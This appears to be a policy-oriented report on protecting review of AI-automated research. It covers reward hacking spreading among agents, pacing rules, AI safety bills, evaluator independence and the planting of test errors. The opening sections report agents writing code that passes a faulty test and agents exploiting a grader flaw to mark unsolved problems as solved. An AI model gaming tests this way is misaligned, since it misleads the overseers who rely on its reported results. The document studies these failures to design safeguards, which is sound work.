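A wrong acceptance does more damage if other agents learn from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

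Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% when agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record marked as accepted. The share fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 agents that worked alone and learned only that the system accepts code that passes the tests, 30 cheated.

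Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat went on to cheat. One likely reason is that the record gave them a working method as well as permission, since the cheat passed a faulty test that no honest code could pass.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than after. When a teammate warned the others about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated if the record already marked it as accepted. The effect could also carry over to other work. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second, compared with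 32% of those whose record had been empty from the start. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

This doesn't happen with every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. Alignment research usually offers some honest way to make progress, so agents doing it might be less likely to cheat.

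Something similar has happened in research, however. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit the flaw spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Anyone who trusted the final count would have been wrong about almost half of the solutions.

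Approving too easily can therefore do more harm than the 1,000-result example suggests. That example treats each wrong acceptance as a separate mistake, but an accepted cheat can also make the next batch of work worse. If agents attempt 20 cheats, a reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of cheats has a 64% chance of letting at least one into the shared record. The chance is 96% for a reviewer who wrongly accepts 15%, and about 11% at the rate of Vaid's AI reviewer.

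Labs can't simply stop agents from sharing their work, because sharing may improve the results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their sycophancy experiment, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, though this comparison rests on single runs. Vaid suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Chen and colleagues' monitors approved the code before each experiment, but the full search for cheating came after the run, when other agents could already have read the results.

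### The case for optimism

Checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it. A person might take a month to think of a training method but an afternoon to see why it works. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them.

AI can also repeat experiments that people would never have time to repeat. The hurried reviewers accepted 188 results, of which 24% are right. If a second check were no better than the first but made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 62 results, of which 65% would be right. A third such check would leave about 40, of which 92% would be right, though it would also reject some correct results. If each repeat takes ten agent-hours at the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues paid, the two extra rounds would cost about $55,000.

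That is very cheap for a large lab, but the benefit depends on the checks making unrelated mistakes. If all three checks rely on the same flawed benchmark, the extra rounds add almost nothing. Experiments on large models would also cost far more than $22 an hour.

Carlsmith's strongest argument is that labs can begin with research they know how to test, and use it to get better at judging the rest. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on how to catch a scheming model, or on whether AI assistance helps people notice flawed arguments. He also finds some comfort in companies' need to evaluate AI's work in every field, because it will lead them to put a lot of effort into learning how.

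Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough. One idea for helping people judge difficult research is to break a question into smaller ones that they can answer. But some of the smaller questions will still need judgment, and current methods don't handle cases where ten papers all rely on the same assumption. A LessWrong comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that AI companies can always measure capabilities by something as simple as revenue, and can try again when they fail, but alignment has no such measure.

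Whether a lab can use these advantages depends on the question it is asking:

| Question | Can the lab test it directly? |
|---|---|
| Does this training make a model less sycophantic? | Yes, with questions and conversations that the agents never saw |
| Does this monitor catch sabotage? | Mostly, by planting sabotage and counting what the monitor misses, but real sabotage may look different |
| Is this proof about AI behavior valid? | Yes, with a proof checker, but people must judge whether it applies to real models |
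| Will a method that works on today's model work on a much more capable one? | Only after someone has built the new model |
| Would the model behave well if it could seize power? | No, because a realistic test would be too dangerous |
| Is all the evidence together good enough to rely on the model? | No, people have to weigh it |

The easy questions can become harder if the agents don't have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but an older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion.

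It also matters who chooses what to measure. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Both findings may hold, because Chen and colleagues' agents worked toward benchmarks that people had chosen, while the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to help create the benchmarks. Agents can't work toward a benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues also warn that a failure too minor to measure in today's models could become dangerous in later ones.

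## Which rules would protect review time as output rises?

The most useful rules are probably those that let reviewers delay a release, or that show how many errors reviewers miss. A mandatory waiting period alone creates time for review, but the company can let it pass without testing anything.

### A wait before AI helps build its successor

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that labs should slow the growth of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law for companies that build the most capable models. The law would bar a lab from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for a period "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially," which a government agency could extend substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must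 Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

This proposal, made in an essay, has no legal force. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version with a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that safety and security staff can use the new model from the start.

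The wait applies to one use of the model, not its release, so a lab could sell the model on the first day and might give outside testers only a few days with it beforehand. Amodei would therefore combine the wait with other rules, including mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and risk assessments whenever a lab starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

If testers have the model throughout the wait, extra days give them a much better chance of seeing rare behaviors. The tester in the section on AI labs could complete 60 eight-hour runs a day. In five days, that tester had a 26% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one of every 1,000 runs. The chance would be 57% in 14 days and 97% in 60.

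Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the wait would delay AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), so the two sets of results aren't independent:

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
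|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

Each new model has its own wait, so the total delay can exceed the length of one wait. But Gould and Bostock point out that research can continue in the meantime with the lab's best older model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

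A lab could get around the rule by improving its models in small steps. Suppose "significantly more capable" means at least 10% better on some scale, and a lab trains three models, each 7% better than the one before. None has to wait, but the third is about 23% better than the model the lab started with. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had to wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a tool that finds bugs in training code can help both safety and capabilities.

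Parekh reports that Anthropic has also postponed the main training run for its next model from November to at least January, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The staff moves may help review more than the postponement does, because they add people who can check the work.

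### What about rivals who don't wait?

A long wait is hard for one lab to adopt alone. Parekh cites Amodei's observation that the leading US labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. If a lab with a three-month lead waits 90 days and its closest rival doesn't wait at all, both can start using equally good models for research at about the same time. A 14-day wait would use up about a sixth of that lead.

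A law that covered every US lab would solve this problem only within the US. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of a US lead of six to twelve months. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Lifland shares the concern about China but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the US lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants development to stop and finds 14 days absurdly short.

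Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Sixty days is useful to a team that needs six more weeks to finish its tests, but it doesn't help much if nobody yet knows how to test for the problem.

The objection that such rules favor incumbents applies more to testing than to waiting. A $5 million audit would hardly matter to a company worth a trillion dollars, but it could stop a start-up. The wait might help companies that are catching up, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside the company.

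Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might prefer to cooperate but each does better by defecting. Lab employees tried to get around this with "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter published on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

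More than 1,200 employees across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, including senior executives, had signed the letter by the next day (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter doesn't propose a waiting period or ask anyone to slow down immediately, so it doesn't protect review time by itself. But labs would accept a long wait more easily if they could check that their rivals were waiting too.

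### Guaranteed time for outside testers

A minimum access period would protect testing more directly than a waiting period before research use. For example, a lab might have to give outside testers a nearly final model at least 30 days before release.

The rule would also need to specify the kind of access. If the lab allows the full 30 days but only five runs at a time instead of 20, the tester's chance of seeing the one-in-1,000 behavior falls from 83% to 36%. A lab could start the period with an early version and make large changes later, so the period should restart after any change that could affect the results.

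The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could include such a rule, but the code is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show this in other ways. A minimum period in the code would therefore have less force than one in the act.

Thirty days could be a needless delay for a small improvement to an existing model. A regulator could allow less time when a more capable model from the same lab has already passed the tests for dangerous abilities.

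### Reviewers who can stop a release

Three US bills would give the government power to block dangerous AI models, which could protect testers better than a fixed number of days. None was law in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
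| Control over release | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| Status | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Revision of a bipartisan July bill, now without formal Republican support |

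The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its text on December 2, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state. All three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

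The SAFE AI Act would protect review the most. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. The act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require "meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Slower growth in capability would also give evaluators fewer new capabilities to test each month.

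*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. A lab that releases a model every three months would release six in that time.

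Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

Hashim and colleagues mention no minimum testing time in any of the three bills. Under the MONITOR Act, though, a developer would have to wait for approval, and an evaluator who ran out of time could, unlike a patent examiner, withhold it until the tests were finished.

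The history of drug approval suggests how that protection could weaken. After companies complained about slow decisions, Congress set deadlines for the FDA in 1992, and approvals then bunched up just before them. An AI regulator with too few staff would probably face the same complaints, so a licensing law would need to fund evaluators as well as give the regulator the power to refuse licenses.

### Who should pay the evaluators?

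Evaluators who depend on a lab for income have a reason to work at the speed it wants. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

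The payment rule would stop a lab from offering a bonus for a good result, but the lab could still threaten to hire a different evaluator next year. KPMG made a similar threat to its own auditor to get a lower fee. A regulator could instead assign evaluators to labs and pay them from a levy on the industry. Labs would have less influence over these evaluators, but the evaluators might know the labs' systems less well.

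The draft bill would also limit the government to blocking models that pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who ran out of time to rule out such a risk probably couldn't stop the release. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic called the policies sensible. The proposal in Amodei's November essay seems to go further, since it would let the government block any model that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public."

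Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with roughly the same access as its employees, would protect review time with less delay because they can prepare while the model is still in training. Parekh explains that Amodei's proposal for them follows the way bank supervisors work. But evaluators who spend every day with a lab's staff may come to share their views. Rotating evaluators between labs would reduce that risk, though they would know each lab's systems less well.

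The White House has moved faster than Congress on outside review. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor hired by then could still get too little time for the audit.

### Planting errors to see how many reviewers catch

An organization doesn't need a new law to find out whether its reviews are getting worse. It can plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find:

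1. Someone outside the review team adds errors to a random sample of items and keeps a secret list.
2. Reviewers check these items along with their normal work, without knowing which ones contain planted errors.
3. The organization counts the planted errors they found.
4. It removes all the planted errors before anyone uses the work. Software should block the release of any item still on the list.

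If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with only 20 planted errors the 95% interval is very roughly 40% to 80%.

The result can also help estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 30 real errors in the same period and caught 60% of all real errors, there were about 50 in total and they missed about 20. At a catch rate of 80%, they would have missed about eight, and at 40%, about 45.

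Twenty planted errors are too few to detect most changes. If the workload doubles and reviewers then find nine of 20, the estimated catch rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, but the drop could easily be due to chance. An organization would need about 385 planted errors in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. A company with 10,000 pull requests a month would have to plant an error in about 4% of them for a month.

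Airports use this method. Software adds an image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener finds out afterwards whether they missed it. This measures how well screeners do and gives them practice with threats they rarely see.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so reviewers' catch rate on them could be higher than their catch rate on real errors. People tend to plant errors that are easy to invent, such as a reversed comparison in one line of code. Real errors have already got past the author and often some automated tests, and many aren't visible in the changed lines, as Yang and colleagues found with bugs in company code. Omissions, such as a safety test nobody thought to run, are also harder to plant.

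Organizations can make the test more realistic by putting back old bugs that once escaped review. But reviewers may recognize these bugs, and an AI reviewer may have seen them in training. Reviewers who know about the program may also read more carefully for a while, which is good for safety but makes the estimate less representative.

Someone with no stake in the result should choose the planted errors, because managers can raise the catch rate by choosing easy ones. A reviewer who rejects every pull request would catch all 20 planted errors, so the organization should also count false alarms on items with no known errors.

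Planting errors adds little delay because the reviewers would have read most of these items anyway. If it takes half an hour to plant and later remove each error, 385 errors take about 190 hours. A smaller company could plant 20 a month and combine the results over a year, though it would take much longer to notice a decline.

### Reporting review alongside output

A company that counts merged pull requests could publish its review figures alongside that count. The figures should list human and automated coverage separately. At the customer-support company that doubled its output, they would have shown human comments becoming rarer as the number of pull requests tripled.

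Reporting figures on code review takes almost no effort and causes no delay, but it may not change anyone's behavior. The figures are also easy to game, because a reviewer can write "looks good" on every pull request. Planting errors in the code would show whether the comments reflected careful reading. AI labs could report similar figures for safety tests, including how many days each outside tester had the model and how many runs they completed.

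A report like this would at least make tradeoffs visible, as Rasmussen recommended. A manager who sees that output rose by 50% while the catch rate fell from 60% to 45% can decide whether the extra output was worth the drop. The audit firms in the FRC's review couldn't have made that comparison for their automated tools.

### Setting hours for each item

An organization can also set a minimum review time, much as South Korea set standard hours for audits. The results there were encouraging but disputed. Evidence from patent examiners also suggests that time per item matters.

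A strict minimum review time for every PR would waste a lot of time. If the team in the first section spent 24 minutes on each of its 200 weekly PRs, it would need 80 hours of review instead of 40. If 60 of the PRs are simple enough for four minutes each, the total falls to 60 hours, but the team would still have to add two reviewers or accept fewer PRs. A poor method for choosing the simple ones would also let risky changes through after only four minutes of review.

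People can meet a minimum-time rule without reading carefully. A reviewer can leave a PR open during lunch, and an auditor can record hours spent on something else. Auditors already under-report their hours when budgets are tight, so time records are unreliable even without such a rule.

Reserving time for each reviewer may work better than timing each item. If four reviewers have ten protected hours each a week, managers can't fill those hours with other work, and the reviewers can spend five minutes on one change and an hour on another. The team would also need to cap intake, as some conferences cap submissions, or the 40 hours would again have to cover 200 PRs. At an average of 24 minutes per PR, the team could accept at most 100 a week, and somewhat fewer to avoid long queues. Authors could respond by making each PR twice as large, so the cap would have to limit size as well as number.
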